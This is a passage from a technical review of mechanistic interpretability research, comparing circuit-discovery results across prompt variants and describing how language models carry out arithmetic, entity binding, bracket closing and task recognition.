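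The fixed circuit size probably contributes to these differences in quality. Some variants may need more edges than others, so a limit of 5 per cent can allow more edges than one variant needs and leave out edges that another needs. One could instead add edges to each circuit until it reached the same faithfulness on its own prompts, but the larger circuits might then transfer better because they contain more edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such an asymmetry in a copying task and attributed it to circuit size. In their largest model, the larger circuits were 92 per cent accurate on the smaller circuits' prompts, while the smaller circuits were 72 per cent accurate on the larger circuits' prompts. One-way transfer is therefore more convincing if it appears at several circuit sizes.

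The noise floor does not address this problem, because resampling the test prompts does not change the circuit. A second circuit, found using new prompts from the same variant, would be a better baseline.

Some one-way results reflect a real loss. Qwen's first-position circuit falls from 0.80 on its own prompts to 0.27 on eighth-position prompts. For the two name orders of IOI, the result depends on the method used to find the circuit. With EAP-IG, GPT-2's ABBA circuit scores 0.59 on ABBA prompts and 0.52 on BABA prompts, so it is weak on both. When Rai and colleagues patched edges one at a time instead, the ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts and 0.54 on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit scored above 0.9 on both.

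With the more direct method, one set of edges is enough for both name orders, but the ABBA circuit lacks something needed for BABA prompts. This is compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 treats the two orders differently, because the same edges can carry different signals.

If a circuit gets worse when it moves, researchers can try to find out which part is responsible. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) did this for models that accept both images and text. It divided each task's circuits into parts that process the data, the question and the answer, then swapped one part at a time between the image and text versions. Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it greatly. This suggests that the mechanisms overlap partially, mainly in how they process the question and answer.

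Successful transfer can also mislead if two tasks have similar outputs. The results of copying a string and of swapping its first and last symbols differ only at the ends, so a circuit that only copies will get most of the swapped string right. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored their circuits only at the positions where the correct outputs differ. Rai and colleagues' tasks mostly avoid this problem because the model has to produce only one token.

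### Overlap is a poor guide to transfer

The seven pairs that failed in both directions had a median edge overlap of 0.45, far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance for two sets that each contain 5 per cent of the edges. Because the circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that each shares about 62 per cent of its edges with the other.

Random sets are a very weak baseline, though. When Rai and colleagues found circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the overlap was 0.58, so 0.45 is somewhat low by comparison. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with two-way transfer, so overlap does not distinguish between them.

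Overlap can also mispredict whether the circuits in a particular pair will work on each other's prompts. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, lower than that of most pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. Yet each addition circuit scored as well on the other task's prompts as that task's own circuit did.

This makes it harder to interpret the results of Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and for comparing years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

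Wu and colleagues conclude that the models use redundant algorithms for what a person would call one task. They argue that because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. An overlap near zero suggests different algorithms much more strongly than an overlap of 0.36 does, but circuits with different edges could still implement the same algorithm. A systematic transfer test between the two groups of templates would be better evidence.

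In one case that suggests this, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. A single case cannot show how common such reversals are, but it is a reason to test an intervention on new wordings before relying on it.

Wu and colleagues also looked at models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which tend to have smaller circuits. As the models became sparser, the overlap between circuits for different templates rose, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may just have been reusing more of their few remaining parts for everything, rather than merging their circuits for different templates.

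They also found that faithfulness, because it is a ratio, can become enormous when the full model does hardly better than the fully ablated one, which helps explain some extreme transfer scores. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, one Qwen circuit scored 2.49 on prompts that identified boxes by colour. The noise floor for those prompts was about 1.22, and no realistic shortfall could exceed that, so the team excluded the pair.

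### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

Rai and colleagues propose to avoid merged circuits by clustering the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which edges account for 99 per cent of the total attribution on each prompt and compress each record to 20 numbers. They cluster the prompts using these numbers, then find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way. The clustering doesn't use the names of the tasks or variants, so it can be used to check those labels.

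In all three models, clustering a mixture of different tasks produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task. Each cluster's circuit generally worked on that task and failed on the others. When the team instead divided the GPT-2 mixture at random, every group contained both tasks and its circuit was faithful to both.

The results within a task were less convincing. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, clustering put the two variants mostly in different groups. The circuits for those groups clearly separated the variants in four of the seven cases, compared with two under random splits. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits. The team also had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic rule produced far too many. A researcher checking a new label would not know the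 number of variants.

Researchers can still use the clusters to decide where to look for differences between circuits. In GPT-2, most ABBA prompts fell into one cluster and most BABA prompts into another, which agrees with the tracing by Franco and colleagues. In Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a cluster. But circuits for prompts in separate clusters do not always differ in what they can do. Llama's prompts for adding two numbers and for adding three fell into entirely separate clusters, even though their circuits are interchangeable.

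## Circuits that differ while the computation stays the same

A circuit search can return different circuits for two sets of prompts even when the model processes both in the same way. If two routes can carry the same information, the circuit needs only one, and a small difference between the prompts can determine which one the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised for certain inputs but work about as well on others.

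### Copying common and rare words

Their main task is pure copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The meaning of the words is irrelevant, so the team could change the words without changing the rule. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, with 703 lower-case words in each band and the same mix of word lengths. All the words in a prompt came from the same band, except in a control condition that mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency.

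The team ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched three times per model in each of five conditions, using new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9 per cent of the time in every band. The smallest does so only 30 to 67 per cent of the time, so its results are less reliable.

The circuits for different bands differ only slightly more than the circuits from repeated searches within one band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within a band. Overlap was lower between bands in all five models, by 0.013 to 0.032, which is too consistent to be chance but small compared with the variation between repeated searches. A researcher who ran one search per band could easily have reported four copying circuits.

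To find out whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a strict core, made up of the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the other edges that the search had found for one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band itself

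An efficiency of 1 means the added edges help all conditions equally, and an efficiency near 0 means they help only their own band. In the largest model, the strict core copied correctly 12 per cent of the time. Adding one band's edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the other conditions, an efficiency of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Efficiency was at least 0.81 in every model.

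In the four larger models, a looser core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the strict core and a full circuit. Edges unique to one band added almost no further accuracy, and only 1 or 2 per cent of them appeared in all three repeated searches.

The team also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time, and success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most half a percentage point. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the swaps worked best at the last word of the prompt and late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. The residual stream may already contain the finished answer by then, so a successful swap does not show how the model computed it.

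Although the circuits for rare and common words are interchangeable, predictions of rare words settled later. When the team read off a provisional prediction at each layer, it settled 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the network for rare words and 61 to 72 per cent of the way through for common words.

### Testing edges or whole components

The strict core's low score depends on which edges the evaluation keeps, a choice that many circuit studies don't discuss. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. For example, if an early attention head sends its output to 300 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection, while source-level evaluation keeps all 300.

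In the largest Pythia model, the strict core scored 12 per cent at edge level and 97 per cent at source level, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. The extra accuracy comes from edges that the search had excluded.

Suppose a circuit found on one group of prompts is tested on another group, whose own circuit has similar components but different edges. Source-level evaluation restores most of the missing edges, so the transfer will probably succeed whatever else the two circuits have in common. Success is therefore weak evidence of a shared computation, while failure is more informative because it occurs even with those edges restored.

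### How much the copying result rules out

The pattern also appears with a different prompt change and a different circuit-discovery method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten filler words from the prompt, the new circuit in Pythia-160M had an overlap of only 0.54 with the standard one, but transfer efficiency was 97 per cent. Circuits found with EAP-IG had a Jaccard edge overlap of 28 to 60 per cent with the ACDC circuits, and also had no consistent advantage on their own band.

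A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject when a nearer noun had the opposite number. Transfer efficiency between three frequency bands was 0.94 to 0.99, and only one of the five models did significantly better on the band its circuit came from, by 1.9 points. The team did not repeat the swaps of internal states on this task.

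On the copying task, all five models showed a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it nearly vanished under zero ablation. That argument is not convincing for the three largest models, which could hardly copy under zero ablation and so had almost no accuracy left to compare. In those models, the advantage was larger under mean ablation, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though not statistically significant. A small contribution specific to each band therefore remains possible.

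The tests could also have missed some differences. They had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. ACDC keeps or drops an edge at all word positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still pass the transfer test. The circuits also don't show what happens inside a component. Franco and colleagues found a difference between name orders in GPT-2 that lies largely in the signals, so a study of this kind could have missed it.

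The search would also have found no difference here if it could never detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore ran it on their small transformers that copy or recall depending on a cue. They used the six in which ablation had already separated the two procedures. The two kinds of prompt differ only in the cue.

In these six models, circuits from repeated searches for one rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Circuit size alone would produce an overlap of about 0.14. Transfer between the rules also failed. The 0.58 difference in overlap is about eighteen times the largest gap between frequency bands, so the method can clearly detect two procedures that depend on different kinds of component. The control does not cover pretrained models whose procedures share most of their parts, which would be a much harder case.

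### Why repeated searches disagree

Redundancy explains much of the difference between circuits. GPT-2's backup name-mover heads take over when the regular ones stop working, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. Suppose that edges X and Y can each deliver the same information, and that ACDC tests X first. Removing X changes little because Y still works, so ACDC deletes X. Removing Y would then destroy the behaviour, so ACDC keeps Y. If ACDC tests Y first, it keeps X instead, which produces a different circuit for the same model.

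The order of testing is partly arbitrary, because the heads in one layer work in parallel. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2, changing only this order. The circuits had 353 edges on average. Across the runs, 608 edges appeared at least once and 174 appeared every time.

EAP-IG scores all the edges at once, so it has no such order, but its circuits depend on the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and found a circuit for each. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. Overlap was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or reworded the prompts.

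The circuit found also depends on the procedure's settings. For a year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the procedure gave circuits with an overlap of 0.09. However, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36, because one circuit had only 10 edges and the other had 28.

Some of the instability reflects real differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the faster EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A label that covers two procedures would produce this variation, because some edges would matter only for some prompts, but so would ordinary differences in names and numbers. An unstable circuit is therefore a reason to look for groups of prompts that the model handles with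 different procedures, but it does not show that such groups exist.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap across resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. Repeated searches for a copying circuit produced circuits that overlapped less than this in all five Pythia models, yet a circuit from one search was almost exactly as accurate on another search's prompts as on its own. A circuit's function can therefore be stable even when its edges are not.

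### Two subnetworks for indirect object identification

Chen and colleagues went further and searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP, a method that gives each edge a "keep" value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values by gradient descent. The training goal rewards right answers, a small number of edges, and poor performance by the rest of the model when the chosen edges are gone. All other edges are set to zero, so the chosen ones have to do the task alone. After finding a first subnetwork, the team added a penalty and searched again:

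overlap penalty = (sum of the keep values of edges in the first subnetwork) / (number of edges in the model)

For IOI in GPT-2, this produced two subnetworks with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each favoured the right name on every test prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other grammar and code datasets, pairs of subnetworks overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every subnetwork was at least 91 per cent accurate.

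The penalty explains only part of this difference. Without it, the subnetworks found by two searches that differed only in their random starting values overlapped by 18.5 per cent on IOI. The two penalised subnetworks also differed mostly in the connections between components. Their components overlapped by 64 per cent, but each subnetwork contained about 70 per cent of GPT-2's components, so random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

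Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that such alternatives should exist. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible sets of edges than distinguishable sums, some sets must have nearly the same effect. When the model scores the right answer clearly above the others, these sets also give the same answer.

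The assumptions are strong for real circuits. Effects are unlikely to add up as assumed when a subnetwork drops 96 per cent of the edges, because later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones. The proof also assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. Each extra test prompt multiplies the number of sums to tell apart, so the argument weakens as the test set grows.

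### What a model can do and what it does

Chen and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which matter only after the model is damaged. Their experiment shows only that GPT-2 contains many sets of edges that can produce the right name when everything else is set to zero. Gradient descent had more than thirty thousand edges to combine, so it could have assembled a solution that the intact model does not use, and several of their results suggest that it did.

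If both subnetworks did the task in the intact model, GPT-2 should still be able to do it after losing either one. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing. Removing the second has almost the same effect. Neither subnetwork can therefore replace the other inside the model, though this is partly because the training goal rewarded this kind of failure.

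Across 20 penalised searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one subnetwork and only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone were enough to choose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. As with copying, the circuits share a common core despite their low Jaccard overlap.

Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge subnetwork from those 11 edges, and it was right 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. The head receives the content it copies but none of the information it normally uses to decide where to attend, so it should attend to every word equally. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it copies. In a prompt with two mentions of "John" and one of "Mary", it would lower the score of "John" more, and the subnetwork would answer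 "Mary". If this explanation is right, the subnetwork solves IOI by counting names, without the selective attention that the head has in the intact model.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. A single chain cannot explain this, because removing one edge would stop the signal. The edges must interact with other routes through the model, which is another reason not to read the three-edge diagram as a description of how GPT-2 does the task.

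When Chen and colleagues barred all three edges, the search found no good subnetwork for IOI as a whole, but it found good ones for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. A subnetwork for one order can succeed by always picking the name in the same position, without identifying which name is repeated, so these results don't confirm that GPT-2 treats the two name orders differently.

A stricter training goal made the circuits more alike. With a different method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.06 when the goal was only to choose the right name. The overlap rose to 0.34 when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so the circuits could still differ substantially. Chen and colleagues think the second goal preserves edges that are irrelevant to the task. It probably also excludes shortcuts that get only the name right.

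Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it suits those artificial conditions. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four search methods, on four tasks in pretrained models. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then checked how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on another. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second set.

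The worse circuit usually lost only a point or two. Zero ablation, which Chen and colleagues used for their subnetworks, could cause much larger losses. When Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for comparing years, zero ablation gave the worse of two variants the better score in 53 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points.

To test their explanation, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 sets per pair, the result is better evidence that the artificial conditions contribute to the errors than guidance on how to avoid them. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on ablation, so it doesn't directly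 show what the intact model uses either.

### Every circuit in a very small network

In a small enough network, one can check every possible circuit, so the results don't depend on a search method. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, an average of about 536 different assignments of logic gates to its neurons fitted the activations.

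They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Both algorithms they tried passed interchange tests perfectly, with 159 successful matches between the algorithms' variables and groups of neurons. When they started with a circuit instead, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Language models might allow fewer explanations than a network trained only on XOR. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four, and a language model has to fit a very large number of tasks into the same components. Real tasks also have far more possible inputs than XOR's four. But the XOR example shows that more than one circuit or algorithm can score perfectly on the usual tests, even with no noise and an exhaustive search.

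It is easier to tell whether two prompts share a computation than to identify the algorithm the model uses. Several algorithms may fit the model equally well, but if intermediate states from one group of prompts work when inserted into prompts from the other, the groups are alike in that respect under any of those algorithms. One weakness of these swaps is that an inserted state can act through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, and Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way can still help predict and control the model.

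### When different circuits mean different computations

A different circuit for each group of prompts is therefore only the start of a case for two computations. The case needs four results:

1. The circuits for the two groups differ in structure.
2. They differ more than circuits from repeated searches within one group, using new prompts each time.
3. Each group's circuit works on its own prompts and fails on the other group's, when tested edge by edge and at several sizes.
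4. Swaps of intermediate states succeed within each group and fail between groups, at a point before the model has finished working out the answer.

The second result guards against noise in the search, and the third against redundant edges. The fourth is needed because a transfer can fail when the model runs the same algorithm in two places. The table applies these standards to three cases.

| Evidence | Frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B | Copying and recall in small transformers | ABBA and BABA in GPT-2 small |
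|---|---|---|---|
| Structure differs | Yes (overlap 0.37) | Yes (overlap 0.21) | Yes, most clearly in signals |
| More than within one group | Barely (0.39 within a band) | Yes (0.79 within a rule) | Yes, the prompts cluster by name order |
| Transfer fails | No | Yes | One way only, and it depends on the method |
| Swaps fail | No, but tested late in the network | Not reported | Not tested on the signals that reach head 9.9 |

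Copying and recall are the clearest case of two computations, since ablation separates them even without the swaps. The evidence on the frequency bands favours one computation at the level of edges. Name order in GPT-2 is an intermediate case, because its prompts divide more cleanly than the frequency bands do, but any second computation probably lies more in the signals than in the edges.

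## Tasks whose procedures have been worked out in detail

Overlap, transfer and swap experiments can show that a model processes two groups of prompts differently, but they reveal little about how it processes either. For a few tasks, researchers have studied the model's parts closely enough to describe the procedure it uses. Rai and colleagues, who ran the mixed-dataset experiments, report that researchers have found several mechanisms for each of a number of tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall, entity binding and code syntax. This is evidence that the task labels group different computations together, but only if a model uses different mechanisms for different inputs rather than running them in parallel on each input.

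### Arithmetic as a collection of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that are each encoded as a single token, not as separate digits. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these blocks were enough to answer the prompts correctly.

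Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. These include 158, the right answer, but also 157 and 168. Other rules depend on one of the two numbers, such as whether the first is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because more rules raise its logit than that of any other number. In the table below, the first rule is the one from layer 24, and the other two rules and all the scores are invented.

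| Rule that fits 226 − 68 | Effect on 148 | Effect on 157 | Effect on 158 | Effect on 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by removing all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and usually fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that fit the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that did not fit it.

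In these procedures, every prompt depends on many rules at once, so losing one rule does limited damage, but different prompts depend on different combinations of rules. For example, 226 − 68 and 232 − 68 both fit the rule for results between 150 and 180, but only the first fits a rule for results ending in 8. Prompts with similar numbers will share most of their rules and prompts with very different numbers will share few, with no obvious place to draw a line between groups. This may partly explain why the number of groups Sun found in addition depended so heavily on the threshold.

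The operators differ more clearly. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were important for that operator alone, so "subtraction" is a better label for this mechanism than "arithmetic". The evidence is weakened by the team's choice of rule types, which they made by looking at the neurons. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it matched the rule's prompts closely enough, with a cut-off of 0.6. By that standard, 91 per cent of the neurons followed at least one rule, but many probably followed it only roughly.

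### A more general method of addition

Later work suggests that the rules are parts of something more orderly. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on each of several circles, like the position of a hand on a clock. The number a has the angle 2πa / T on a circle with period T, and the main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

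Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 26 + 37, the angles on the circle with period 10 represent 6 and 7, and their sum wraps past 10 to 3, the last digit of the answer. The circle with period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the circle with period 100 shows roughly how large it is, so 63 is the only number that fits all three.

Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's representation of the sum with nine numbers, one for the sum's size and two for each of four circles. At some layers, patching in these nine numbers restored the right answer better than patching in a general-purpose summary of 27 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, though they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also accept that a model may use this method alongside others.

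The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is active once every ten numbers, so it could be both one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules and part of a circle with period 10. The accounts differ mainly on whether such neurons form a general method.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that human-defined task categories correspond to units of computation in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six steps around it. When the researchers patched the result of the addition from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100,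 in over 60 per cent of cases. It never answered with a month. Patching from questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. Patching in the other direction also worked, with the result of 6 + 8 producing February in a months question.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one MLP block. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the block left it at 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the total on a circle with a particular period. For 18 + 4, the cluster with period 10 indicates a last digit of 2, and the cluster with period 2 indicates an even number. The clusters are parallel procedures, since the model combines their results on every sum. When the team removed the two neurons that track odd and even, the model gave less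 probability to the right month and more to the months next to it.

People therefore treat adding numbers and counting forward in months, weekdays or hours as four tasks, but the model uses largely the same computation for all of them, then converts the result for the last three. These steps can fail separately. When the model answered months questions incorrectly, patching showed that it had still computed the right total in 63 per cent of swaps.

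Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts totals to months. Other models may add differently even if they represent numbers similarly. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition can learn several strategies when the answer is a single token. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that general methods and looser rules may also coexist in one model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one with separate pathways for a number's rough size and its finer details.

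### Three ways to retrieve an item from a list

An entity-binding prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then ask what Tim loves. Li and colleagues found that tracking the position of the relevant statement explained how a small Gemma model answered questions about the beginning and end of a list, but not the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already identified two other mechanisms that help there:

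- The positional mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth statement and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth statement.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the statement that contains the word "Tim" and retrieves what goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which the model has set up in an earlier step.

All three lead to "tea", so the answer does not show which one the model used. To tell them apart, the team wrote a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then patched the activation at the end of this prompt into the first prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. A signal for position would indicate the second statement, so the model should answer "jam". A signal for the word "Ann" should lead to "ale", and a pointer to "pie" should lead to "pie". If the patch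 had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The team ran this test on lists of 20 statements with three items each. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer for statements at either end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from statements close to the correct position, so the model seems to represent positions in the middle less precisely. The other two mechanisms gave a more precise signal.

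Whether the lexical or the reflexive mechanism mattered more depended on what the question asked for. In a transformer, a word can receive information only from words before it. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store information about "Tim" at "tea", but it can't store information about "tea" at "Tim". The lexical mechanism can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" but not "Who loves tea?", which requires a pointer. As expected, the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its statement, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when it came first.

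To test whether the "pointer to pie" was just the answer "pie", the team changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. This suggests that the earlier layer holds a pointer, which fails if its target is missing, and that the answer itself appears one layer later.

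Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that gives each statement a score and adds up the contributions of the three mechanisms:

score = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is highest at the indicated position and falls off gradually on either side, more slowly in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms raises the score of a single statement. The team compared the causal model's predictions with the language model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. The full version scored 0.95 on average. A version that always picked the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every statement as equally likely (0.50). The table shows the results of leaving out one term.

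| Terms in the causal model | Answer comes first in its statement | Answer comes last in its statement |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The mechanisms run in parallel, but the balance between them changes so much that some inputs are handled by nearly separate procedures. The model relies on different mechanisms to support the positional one when answering "Who loves tea?" and "What does Tim love?", although the two questions look like the same task to a person. To that extent, the label "entity binding" groups different procedures together. The balance also changes along the list, which may explain why the circuit for the first of eight positions failed on the last one in Qwen2.5-7B.

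The team found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The patched prompts make the three mechanisms point to different answers, which rarely happens in ordinary text. The results show which mechanism determines the output in a conflict, but an overridden mechanism might still be able to find the answer on its own. The lexical mechanism also became weaker when the researchers put more filler text between the statements, so a circuit for short lists might describe long documents badly.

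### Closing brackets with reliable and unreliable parts

In *Failure by Interference* (2025), Rai, Moran and colleagues studied a simple programming task in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. The model reads a line of code with one to four open brackets and has to close them all. Each run of one to four closing brackets is a single token, so the model mainly chooses among four tokens. Every model was always right with one or two brackets, but all the GPT-2 models got every four-bracket prompt wrong.

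The researchers tested whether the models have a procedure for two brackets but lack one for four, as those scores might suggest. For each attention head and neuron that directly affects the output, they checked which of the four tokens it favoured most. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were at least 70 per cent accurate for one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 per cent.

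Most parts were therefore reliable on only some of the prompts, but stayed active on the others. Many raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. One CodeLlama neuron favours a single bracket when its activation is negative and both three and four brackets when it is positive, so on four-bracket prompts it strengthens a wrong answer as well as the right one. The model's output depends on the sum of these contributions, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable parts outweigh the reliable ones.

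If that is right, strengthening the reliable parts should correct the mistakes. The team ranked the attention heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on both three and four brackets. The team strengthened the same heads for every prompt, so the improvement did not depend on identifying the case first. On four brackets, the method failed only with GPT-2 small.

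These procedures mostly run in parallel, and the number of brackets changes which ones determine the answer. A large difference in accuracy between two groups of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate procedure for each group. This also applies to Sun's groups of addition problems, which rest partly on differences in accuracy.

The study provides less evidence about how the model counts brackets. A late attention head can favour the right token because earlier parts of the model have computed the answer, so one accurate head may not be the whole mechanism. The prompts within each group differed only in the number inside the brackets. The researchers acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate how well their method works, and that their analysis could miss parts whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

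### Function vectors as signals for a task

Before a model can carry out a task, it has to work out which task the prompt calls for. Human labels may match this step better than they match the procedures that follow. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small", followed by a new word. They extracted a signal for the task in three steps:

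1. Run many prompts for one task and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Choose the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

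The result is the task's function vector. In GPT-J, this vector comes from the same ten heads for every task, so the task label corresponds to the vector's content rather than to a particular set of heads.

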